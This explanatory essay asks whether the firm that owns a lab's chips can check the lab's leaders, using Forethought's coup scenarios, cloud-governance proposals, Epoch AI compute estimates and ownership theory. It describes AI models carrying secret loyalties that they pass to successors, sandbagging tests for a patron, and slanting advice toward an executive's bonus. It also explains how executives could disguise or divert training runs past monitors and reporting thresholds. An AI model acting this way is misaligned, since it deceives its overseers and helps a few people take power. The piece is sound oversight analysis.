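# Vertically integrated AI developers: when the lab and the compute owner are the same firm

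## How can the owner of the computers act as a check on an AI lab's leaders?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips. OpenAI and Anthropic grew by renting theirs from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are each part of a firm that owns the data centres. This difference affects costs and competition. It also determines whether anyone outside the lab's chain of command can see what the chips are doing and, if necessary, turn them off.

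*Compute* is the computing capacity, mostly AI chips in data centres, used to make and run a model. *Training* builds the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the *weights*, until the model does its tasks well. A finished model consists of little else. *Inference* runs the finished model to do work, from answering one question to writing software with a hundred thousand copies at once. Anyone who has both the weights and enough compute can run the model, and nobody can run it without both. A laptop has far too little compute to do much with the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day).

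The *compute owner* is the firm that owns or operates the data centres a lab uses, whether or not it also owns the lab. The few with the largest fleets of data centres are called *hyperscalers*. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how such firms could help regulate AI, counts Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle among them, along with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. An *integrated developer* is a firm that owns both a frontier lab and most of the compute the lab uses. Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance fit that description more or less well, as does SpaceX, which owns the lab SpaceXAI.

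### The danger from inside

An *insider* here is someone whose position in the firm gives them access to its strongest models or its compute. An engineer could be an insider, but top executives matter most. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The paper describes what insiders might do. It also covers the threat from heads of state and generals, but it puts the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

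The paper's argument starts from the fact that dictators have ordinarily needed other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to carry out policies, and enough of the workforce has to keep turning up. Any of them can refuse, and historically the chance that they would has held leaders back. Leaders would no longer need these people if AI systems could do all of their jobs. From this, the paper derives three things that could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

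One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a few leaders, which can arise without anyone plotting a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a lab replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would slow the work down. The system will then carry out legal orders that human engineers might have refused, including some that would later help with a coup.

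*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) offers a small hint of this kind of loyalty in present-day models. The study asked eight models from eight labs how much a fictional company should spend on investments such as a $75,000 research programme. The material given to the models showed that the company's chief executive would collect a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the forecast fell $30,000 short, so cutting the programme would secure the bonus. Two sentences in the instructions specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1% of the budget on average, compared with 4.3% for models reporting to the auditor.

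That gap is modest and statistically weak (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), and three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus even when they reported to the chief executive. A follow-up with four of the models is more persuasive. Each model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The shift towards cutting was 12.2 percentage points when the chief executive got the bonus and 4.2 when the other executive did. The instructions asked the models to be objective and didn't tell them to favour anyone. Still, slanting a budget memo is very different from helping with a coup, and most of the models tested were small or already old.

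A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users and the law while working for somebody else. Forethought describes how a chief executive could order the AI workforce that does the lab's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation does the same to its successors, with no human engineer involved, until models descended from the first are running military equipment that has passed every security test. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. In April 2025 Forethought judged such deception still basic and easy to discover, but expected it to get harder to find. Auditors may have weaker AI than the lab they are auditing, or may not get to see enough of the model and its training data.

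Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to dangerous capabilities in weapons design, hacking, strategic planning and public persuasion. People could use these capabilities to hold each other in check if everyone had them. But a handful of people with sole access might not even need loyal AI inside the army, because they could hack the military's autonomous systems or secretly build their own weapons. They might not need to win over or defeat the whole army either, as long as everyone else stayed out of it. The paper cites the 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin), in which about 60 troops deposed the president, and the 1981 coup in Ghana, which 10 soldiers carried out.

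These dangers reinforce each other. Openly loyal AI inside a lab is the obvious tool for inserting secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best models makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to find.

All of this is a forecast about stronger AI, and no such power grab has occurred. Forethought said in April 2025 that every one of these risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than the AI of the day, which was too limited to help significantly with a coup. Models have improved enormously since then, so that judgement is less reassuring now. But Forethought had in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. AI with open or secret loyalties would also have to be in use throughout governments and armies to be most dangerous, and armies still consist mostly of people.

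### Why executives might get what nobody else has

Anyone can now pay for a subscription and use a very good model, but Forethought gives several reasons to think that access to the most capable models will not stay this open.

The cost of training a frontier model keeps rising, so fewer firms can afford one, and labs use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research completely, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did at the then-current pace. About three years separated GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic, from ChatGPT. If the estimate is even close to right, a lab that holds back its best model for a few months could be far ahead of everyone outside.

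When Forethought published its account, a lab's employees could often use versions of a model with few safety guardrails, and the public got a more restricted version later. As models become more dangerous, labs have good reasons to give fewer people access to either version. Those reasons apply to chief executives too, but they are unusually well placed to get an exemption. They could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on the grounds that the restrictions waste their time, or that keeping logs exposes the company to lawsuits. Meanwhile, once AI does the research, staff may lose their best argument for access, which is that they need the models for their work. The people who might have noticed something odd, and refused to go along with it or told a journalist, would no longer be involved in the work.

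Senior figures have a large say in how a lab divides its chips between projects, and could steer more of them towards their own. This matters even if everybody has the same model, because with more chips, more copies can work at once and each can spend longer on a problem. In Forethought's illustration, an AI company in 2030 could likely run between one and ten billion copies if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain in computation. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, so together they would supply the labour of 5 to 50 billion people. These totals depend almost entirely on the efficiency assumption and shouldn't be read as a prediction. But because more chips provide more labour, letting a thousand employees use a model is a weak safeguard if one person decides what 90% of the chips do.

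Some of these reasons are more speculative than others. The claim that executives would exempt themselves from monitoring is a guess about their behavior, but influencing who gets the chips is already part of their job.

Executives might also hide how capable their models are. In April 2025, labs did not have to tell the public what the models they used internally could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests when the person it served wanted it to look weaker.

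### What a separate owner adds

Nearly every step in these scenarios takes compute, and the ambitious ones take a lot. An executive who controls the model's weights would still need chips to train a disloyal successor, or to run millions of copies that plan and hack on the executive's behalf.

If a lab rents its chips, they belong to a firm that the lab's leaders do not control. That firm can see part of what the lab does with the chips, limit how many it gets and, as a last resort, cut it off. Together, these powers are the *compute check*.

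Heim and colleagues describe the same powers more formally, as four things a compute provider can do: keep models and data secure, record who uses how much compute, verify what customers claim about their work, and enforce rules by restricting access. They compare providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block illicit transfers. They wanted providers to help governments enforce rules on AI companies. They were not writing about a chief executive who turns a company's models to private ends, and their scheme only partly applies to that case. A provider can tell roughly how much compute a customer is using and whether the work is training or inference, but it can't tell what a model is learning without access to the customer's code and data. It might therefore notice a huge, unexplained block of inference, but not a hidden loyalty slipped into an ordinary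 training run.

The case for an outside check depends more on how hard it is for the lab's leaders to remove than on how well it can detect wrongdoing. Forethought recommends many safeguards inside the lab, but admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. A chief executive can dismiss the lab's head of security, but not another company's staff. Partly for this reason, Forethought favours spreading decisions across several firms. It adds that many people who would seize power if the opportunity arose would never work to create that opportunity, so even a check that could be beaten is useful if it stops the opportunity from arising by default.

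The owner of a lab's computers can have strong leverage over the lab, as became clear when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres, so Microsoft could have threatened to cut off its compute despite having no seat on the board. But that leverage worked in favour of Altman and against the directors whose job was to oversee him, and he was back within days.

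In an integrated developer, one chief executive runs both the lab and the data centres. The data centre staff still keep records, if only to plan capacity. Heim and colleagues would hold them to the same duties as an outside provider, so that a company could not escape the rules by labelling its own use of compute as internal. That would help a regulator who asks for the records, but it would do less for an engineer who notices that tens of thousands of chips are working on a project nobody will describe, because the engineer would have to take questions to the same management that ordered the project. If the lab rented its compute, the chief executive would have to explain the project to another company or hide it from that company.

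Renting compute may not be safer, because a cloud company strong enough to stop a lab's leaders has its own leaders and may also have its own frontier lab. It is unclear whether a separate compute owner reduces the danger of a power grab or only moves it to a few cloud companies. It is also unclear what could provide the same check in firms where one person already controls both the lab and the data centres.

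## Which AI developers own their computers, and how completely?

Google owns more AI compute than any other company but still rents some. It agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). Meta has signed rental deals with several companies, including Google. Integrated developers can therefore have outside compute owners, but such an owner is a significant check on a lab only if a large part of the lab's work runs on the owner's chips and the lab would struggle without them.

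### Owning chips and using them

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI. It estimates separately who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them, and the results differ a lot. OpenAI uses an enormous number of chips but owns hardly any, while Google owns far more than DeepMind uses.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by converting chip makers' reported revenue into numbers of chips, then dividing those chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of big purchases. Chips that a lab rents count as the cloud company's. Because some chips are much faster than others, the estimates are in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), where one H100e is the peak 8-bit processing power of a single Nvidia H100. A TPUv7, one of the chips Google designs for itself, is about 2.3 H100e. The unit ignores differences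 in memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to a chip's performance in practice.

Five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's newsletter gave lower, rounded shares of about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Google held the most, with around 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Of the five hyperscalers, only Oracle has no notable lab of its own, so most of the world's AI compute belongs to companies that also build large models.

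These shares are uncertain because they count all the chips that makers have sold, including some not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and only 12 million if it takes six. Outside investors also co-own some of the data centres that Epoch credits to xAI (now SpaceXAI), and will co-own Hyperion, a site Meta is building. This shared ownership probably matters little for the compute check, since an investor can own part of a data centre without any say over what runs in it.

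The figures for use cover research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
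| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling as the capacity grew, and dividing the power by what each kind of chip draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives a similar result, 1.64 million H100e.

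Anthropic's number is shakier, because it depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor is not an ideal source for this. Still, two Amazon campuses thought to serve Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e between them, so a total above a million is plausible. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all its chips sat in two well-documented campuses. (The documentation has a slightly higher median for it, 635,000.)

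Google doesn't publish DeepMind's allocation, so Epoch AI has to build the number from parts. It starts with about 3.4 million H100e that Google had up and running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other businesses. Some of that half is really DeepMind's, because businesses that pay for Gemini, DeepMind's main model, mostly get it through Google Cloud. The estimate assumes that DeepMind's models take 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half:

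0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

46% of 3.4 million is about 1.58 million. But the 35% could be anywhere from 20% to 61%, and the 57% anywhere from 40% to 81%, so DeepMind might have between a third and two-thirds of Google's running chips. Other evidence doesn't settle the question. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put DeepMind's training at roughly 40% of all Google's compute. If that were right, training and the chips that run Gemini for consumers would use up the whole non-Cloud half, leaving nothing for advertising, search and Google's other AI uses.

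Meta's range is wide for a similar reason. Its lab competes for chips with the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which bring in most of Meta's revenue. Epoch AI guesses that the lab gets about half of the 1.7 million H100e Meta had running, with a range of 33% to 81%, and calls this estimate "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

For both labs, the top of the range is at least two and a half times the bottom, so an outsider would have trouble telling from public information whether either lab had quietly doubled its compute over a few months.

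### Google and Meta

Google comes about as close to fully owning its computers as any frontier developer. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents of computing power. It also runs the data centres and the cloud business, but it depends on other companies to manufacture the chips.

Google Cloud's outside customers include Anthropic, Meta and, since 2025, OpenAI. They compete with DeepMind for chips, which somewhat limits how many DeepMind can have. This limit is commercial, and Google's management can ease it whenever it likes by turning customers away. Customers cannot see what DeepMind is doing, and if one left, Google would have more chips to give DeepMind.

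Google does rent chips from SpaceX, but the 110,000 chips probably amount to about 280,000 H100e, less than 6% of what Google already owned at the end of 2025. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, though Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says Google wants more. SpaceX has told investors that its cloud contracts generally let either side leave on those terms, so it could presumably end the deal too. Losing the chips would inconvenience Google but not threaten DeepMind, which might not be using them at all.

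Meta rents much more, relative to what its lab uses. Unlike the other four hyperscalers it has had no cloud business, although it may begin selling some capacity. In 2025 it signed these deals, as Epoch AI lists them:

| Supplier | Reported value | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | to the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | six years | $1.6 billion |
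| Oracle | $20 billion (unconfirmed) | not known | perhaps $3 billion |
| Nebius | $3 billion | five years | $0.6 billion |

Very little of the capacity Meta rents from CoreWeave and Nebius, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, was running by the end of 2025. CoreWeave's accounts imply that Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the full rate. Epoch's best guess is that rented chips supplied the equivalent of about 91,000 H100s in December 2025, roughly a tenth of what Meta's lab used, but it gives a 25% chance that they supplied nothing.

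The rented share should be far larger once all four deals are running. The deals total $7 billion or $8 billion a year, which would pay for 600,000 to 700,000 H100e at the price Epoch assumes ($1.34 per H100e-hour). Meta's own data centres supplied the lab with about 890,000 H100e at the end of 2025. They have presumably supplied more since, and Meta signed a further deal with CoreWeave in April 2026, so it's hard to say where the rented share will settle, though about a third wouldn't be surprising. Of the integrated developers in the US, Meta has the largest share of its compute owned by other firms. But the rented chips belong to four different firms, and each can see and switch off only its own portion.

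### SpaceX, tenant turned landlord

Before 2026, xAI was the only large independent lab that owned most of its compute. SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). xAI's chips were mainly at two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds around 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented capacity, perhaps including an Oracle cluster on which xAI trained Grok 2 in 2024. On these figures, xAI owned about nine-tenths of its compute, a share similar to Meta's at the time.

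Since then the two firms have gone in opposite directions. SpaceX's compute capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to mid-2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and the company began renting it out. In May it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, possibly in part for a technical reason. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. By November, rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue while Musk sidelined in-house projects such as Grok Imagine, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

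Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has grown quickly. In May, the price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings. The rate will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. Either company can leave with 90 days' notice, but can't give that notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

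The October figures don't include a number of chips, but the earlier price allows a rough estimate. In SpaceX's June prospectus, $1.25 billion a month rented about 325,000 chips. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000, or still more than 500,000 if SpaceX now charges 50% more. Google's 110,000 chips and a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI are in addition to that. SpaceX may well be renting out more compute than it keeps for its own lab.

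None of this gives SpaceXAI an outside compute owner. Anthropic and Google could hurt SpaceX's revenue by leaving, but they can't see what SpaceXAI trains on the chips it has kept, or switch those chips off. If they left, SpaceX would get back the chips they use. It told the US securities regulator that the Anthropic capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or used for its own models. SpaceX has also kept important work in-house. It said in its May prospectus, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

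### The renters and their suppliers

OpenAI still rents nearly all its computers, but it no longer depends on Microsoft alone, as it did when its board dismissed Altman. As of 2026 its main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it has also signed deals with Google and Amazon.

Anthropic has long relied on Amazon and Google for computing, and in 2026 it added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers. It is the main and perhaps only user of a large Amazon campus in Indiana, which held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, around 40% of Anthropic's estimated total. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud and $31 billion to Microsoft. The prospectus also listed more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. Anthropic would no longer be purely a renter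 if it came to own those TPUs. It may lease them instead, as *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) includes "Broadcom leases" among the company's long-term commitments.

Microsoft and Amazon have in-house labs alongside their cloud businesses. Both labs appear well behind Google's and Meta's, and Epoch AI presumes that they use much less compute, but it has no good estimate for either. The labs could be quite large by now, since their parent companies have so many chips. If one of them reached the frontier, its owner would become an integrated developer without having to buy more chips.

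Microsoft also rents compute. CoreWeave got 72% of its 2025 revenue from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft. Microsoft provides some of this rented compute to its own customers, so the company a lab pays for compute doesn't always own the chips.

### Would losing a rental stop a training run?

Losing some of its chips would usually only slow a lab, because the final training run of a new model takes up less of a lab's compute than one might expect. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final runs. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. By the end of that year, Meta's lab had the equivalent of about a million H100s. Runs have surely grown since, but a lab that lost a fifth of its chips could probably keep its most important run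 going by postponing experiments or serving fewer customers.

A large run needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, so the owner of the site where it takes place can stop it by turning them off. The lab would then have to restart from a saved copy somewhere else. This could be slow, especially for Anthropic, whose chips come from Nvidia, Google and Amazon and aren't interchangeable. SpaceX's difficulties with Colossus 1 suggest that even a company with its own sites can't always combine them. But a lab given 90 days' notice could use that time to plan the move.

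Google could lose its SpaceX rental without much trouble, and SpaceXAI has little rented compute to lose. Losing CoreWeave or Oracle would hurt Meta once those deals reach full size, but Meta could still train a frontier model in its own data centres.

A year of SpaceX compute at the full rate would cost Anthropic about $37 billion, while it expects to pay roughly $46 billion under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, according to figures Cape Fear Advisors took from its amended filing. Because SpaceX's chips are expensive, they make up a smaller share of Anthropic's compute than of its spending. Even so, Anthropic could lose them by the end of May 2027, before much of the capacity meant to replace them has arrived. It could still train a frontier model on what it rents from Amazon and Google, but it would have to cut back sharply on something else.

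The table below lists developers in order from full renting to full ownership. The last column is a judgement based on the sizes of the deals, since no lab publishes where it trains its models.

| Lab | Compute its own firm owns | Main outside owners in 2026 | If the largest outside owner withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Could halt a run at that owner's site; would slow the rest |
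| Anthropic | Almost none | Amazon, Google, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Could halt a run at that owner's site; would slow the rest severely |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About nine-tenths at the end of 2025, probably less as rentals grow | CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius | Would slow a run |
| Microsoft's in-house lab | Presumably most | CoreWeave and similar firms, if the lab uses their chips at all | Probably little effect |
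| SpaceXAI | About nine-tenths at the end of 2025 | Possibly Oracle | Almost no effect |
| Google DeepMind | Nearly all | SpaceX, from October 2026 | Almost no effect |
| Amazon's in-house lab | Presumably all | None known | No effect |

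## What is lost when the lab and the compute owner are the same firm?

Google's data centre staff can record what its chips are doing and turn them off, but they work for the same chief executive as the lab. Management therefore decides whether they monitor the chips, which records they keep and whom they tell. Heim and colleagues attribute four capacities to compute providers: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. Shared management weakens some of these more than others.

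### What a provider can see and do

A provider secures the buildings and hardware with guards, cameras, firewalls and barriers that keep one customer's work apart from another's. The lab handles the rest, including which of its staff can log in and what they can open. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought good practice on both sides would stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a state's best hackers. These measures do even less against a lab's chief executive, who doesn't need to break in. But providers meter the data entering and leaving their data centres, so an executive who copied a model's weights to another site would leave a trace in another company's logs, though one model's weights would be easy to miss among a large lab's ordinary traffic.

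Integration does little harm to security, and it may even help against outside thieves, because the lab has one fewer supplier to trust. But when a lab rents its compute, its staff can't enter the data centre and the data centre's staff can't read the lab's files, whereas in a single firm one executive can grant both kinds of access.

Providers keep records for their own reasons, such as billing, maintenance and catching fraud. The data vary in how much they reveal about a customer's work:

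| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster (a group of linked machines) | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
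| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | No need to |

When a lab rents compute, both it and the provider have records of the same work. The lab's chief executive can order staff to delete the lab's logs but has no control over the provider's. An integrated firm collects the same data, since nobody could run millions of chips without it, but there is only one set of records, and management decides how long to keep them. A renting lab's finance department also gets a bill that it can compare with what the staff say they used. An integrated firm has no such bill, because it has already paid for its chips, and they cost about the same whichever project uses them.

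Verifying means checking a customer's claims against what the chips did. A provider can calculate how much compute a customer used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours of use and how heavily they were used. With billing data alone, it can calculate the most the customer could have used.

A compute provider can usually tell the type of work too. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work together at a nearly constant load, exchange data in regular patterns and send little data outside, whereas a model that serves the public has to keep sending out answers. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on technical data from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy in a commercial data centre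 would probably be lower. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if every false alarm went to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a training run by altering its pattern, or split it between providers so that no provider sees all of it.

A compute provider knows very little about a lab's work beyond the type and amount of compute it uses, and doesn't know which safety tests the lab ran. Providers don't look at customers' code or data without permission, unless they have to fix a fault or obey a legal order. Some chips, including the H100, have a sealed area called a *trusted execution environment*, which might one day let a customer prove a single fact about a job without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this technique for commercial use.

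An integrated firm could search for a hidden loyalty much more effectively than a cloud company can, because no customer contract stops its infrastructure staff from reading the lab's code. But its internal inspector would need management's support. Without it, the inspector would see only what the lab chose to show.

Enforcement is technically easy, because whoever controls the hardware can suspend an account, reduce the number of chips or stop a job. But a provider generally doesn't know which model is running, so it can't block one dangerous model without also disrupting the lab's other work. US law in 2024 also gave the government no explicit power to make a provider stop a training run because of what someone might later do with the model. A provider that wanted to step in would have had to rely on its own terms of service. No such terms apply inside an integrated firm, where a site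 operator who turned off the chief executive's project would be disobeying orders.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked when one firm should buy another. No contract can cover everything that might happen. It can grant specific rights, such as the use of 100,000 chips for three years, but somebody has to decide whatever it leaves open. Grossman and Hart call the power to make those decisions *residual rights of control* and define ownership as having these rights.

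In the property-rights model of the firm, two managers each make an investment that they can't specify in a contract, such as the effort of adapting to the other's business. Later they bargain over questions the contract left open. If the talks fail, each asset's owner decides how to use it, so owning more assets strengthens a manager's bargaining position. A manager who owns nothing expects to do badly and therefore invests less from the start. A merger gives the buyer more control, but it weakens the other manager's incentive to invest.

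Grossman and Hart's reasoning also applies to chips, although they were writing about efficiency and their managers want profits, not political power. Suppose a provider's engineers notice an enormous job that the lab won't explain, and the contract doesn't cover this. Because the provider owns the chips, it can decide to ask questions, save the logs or refuse to renew the deal. The lab can protest or sue, but it can't give the engineers orders. In an integrated firm, the engineers' question and the lab's answer would go up separate chains of command to the same chief executive.

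Grossman and Hart also assumed that a merger doesn't in itself make anything easier to observe. Any audit a parent company can carry out on its subsidiary could also be written into a contract between separate firms. Similarly, a compute owner's meters work equally well whoever owns the lab, but a merger changes who can act on the readings against the lab's wishes.

Their theory also implies that renting doesn't guarantee a check on the lab, because the compute owner can give up control by contract. A lab with enough bargaining power could obtain strict limits on monitoring and a long notice period, leaving the provider with little to decide. Labs and cloud companies publish few of their terms, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

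### How Google and Meta divide their compute

At Google, the AI lab and the computing infrastructure both come under Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running DeepMind day to day in August 2026, reports to Pichai, according to Nusca (2026). Amin Vahdat, whose team is responsible for Google's chips, data centres and network, also reports to Pichai, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Google names new chief of AI infrastructure buildout*.

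Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that he spends an hour a week on how chips are allocated and has figures for each project and team. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), he told investors that Google starts with what DeepMind needs to build frontier models, then works through long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. This costs Google revenue, as Cloud would have earned more that quarter if it had been able to meet demand. By October Pichai was describing the policy as "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

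Google can turn away new Cloud customers, but its existing contracts firmly limit how much compute Pichai can give DeepMind. He told the Cheeky Pint podcast that anything Google commits to a customer is "sacrosanct", and by mid-2026 Cloud had a $514 billion backlog of signed business. In Grossman and Hart's terms, those customers hold specific rights that restrict what Google can do with its own chips. No such contracts protect the chips that serve Search, YouTube or internal research.

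Outside analysts disagree about who is winning the internal competition. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis thought Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, had probably gained more control over how compute is allocated. That opinion was based on Google's internal politics and is hard to reconcile with Pichai's account two months later. Either way, Pichai can overrule both Kurian and the lab.

The supply of chips is unpredictable for researchers lower in the company. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, is based partly on interviews with people who had left to found startups and who may be more critical than those who stayed. One of them, Andrew Dai, said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Another, Anna Goldie, said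 that Google offered her more computing power to stay, and that at her own startup she doesn't need to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

Google has also tried to divide compute with something closer to a market. Before it merged its two AI labs in 2023, researchers at one of them, Google Brain, received credits to spend on chips, at prices that rose and fell with demand. Fortune (2015) reported that Alphabet planned to charge its experimental businesses for Google's computing. Internal charges leave a record of who used what, and anyone who diverted chips would have to spend someone's credits. But the record can be misleading. Goldie recalled researchers using their teammates' credits while the teammates were asleep or on vacation.

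Less information is public about Meta. Epoch AI thinks the lab's share of Meta's compute, roughly half in mid-2025, has probably grown since Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". In January 2026 Zuckerberg created a group called Meta Compute, with two heads. According to Converge Digest, Santosh Janardhan builds and operates the data centres, and Daniel Gross handles long-term capacity planning. Both reported directly to Zuckerberg in early 2026, according to The Information. Meta has had no cloud customers, so its lab's main internal competitor for compute has been the advertising business, which also answers to Zuckerberg.

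### Diverting 5% of DeepMind's chips

Imagine that an executive secretly moves 5% of DeepMind's compute to a private project for 30 days. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 1.583 million H100e at the end of 2025. If each H100e can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the project achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the calculation is:

1,583,000 × 5% = 79,150 H100e

79,150 × 10¹⁵ × 40% = 3.17 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

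3.17 × 10¹⁹ × 2,592,000 seconds = 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Each of these inputs could be off by a fair amount. The two ends of Epoch AI's range for DeepMind would give about 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The speed is roughly an H100's peak for 16-bit calculations. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the total could double. Heim and colleagues use a more cautious figure, in which 60,000 H100s take 90 days to do 10²⁶ operations at 34% utilisation. At that rate, the executive's project would do about 4.4 × 10²⁵.

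The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The diverted chips would pass that threshold on the fourth day. In the US, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. The diverted chips would take about 37 days to reach it, so a 30-day diversion would fall just short.

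California's law might still cover a model that stays below the threshold, because when a developer modifies an existing model, the law also counts the compute used to make the original. A larger problem is that developers count their own compute, so if the executive hides the project from the staff who file the reports, the regulator won't hear about it. Both thresholds also apply only to training, so the executive could spend the whole month running copies of a finished model without adding to the total.

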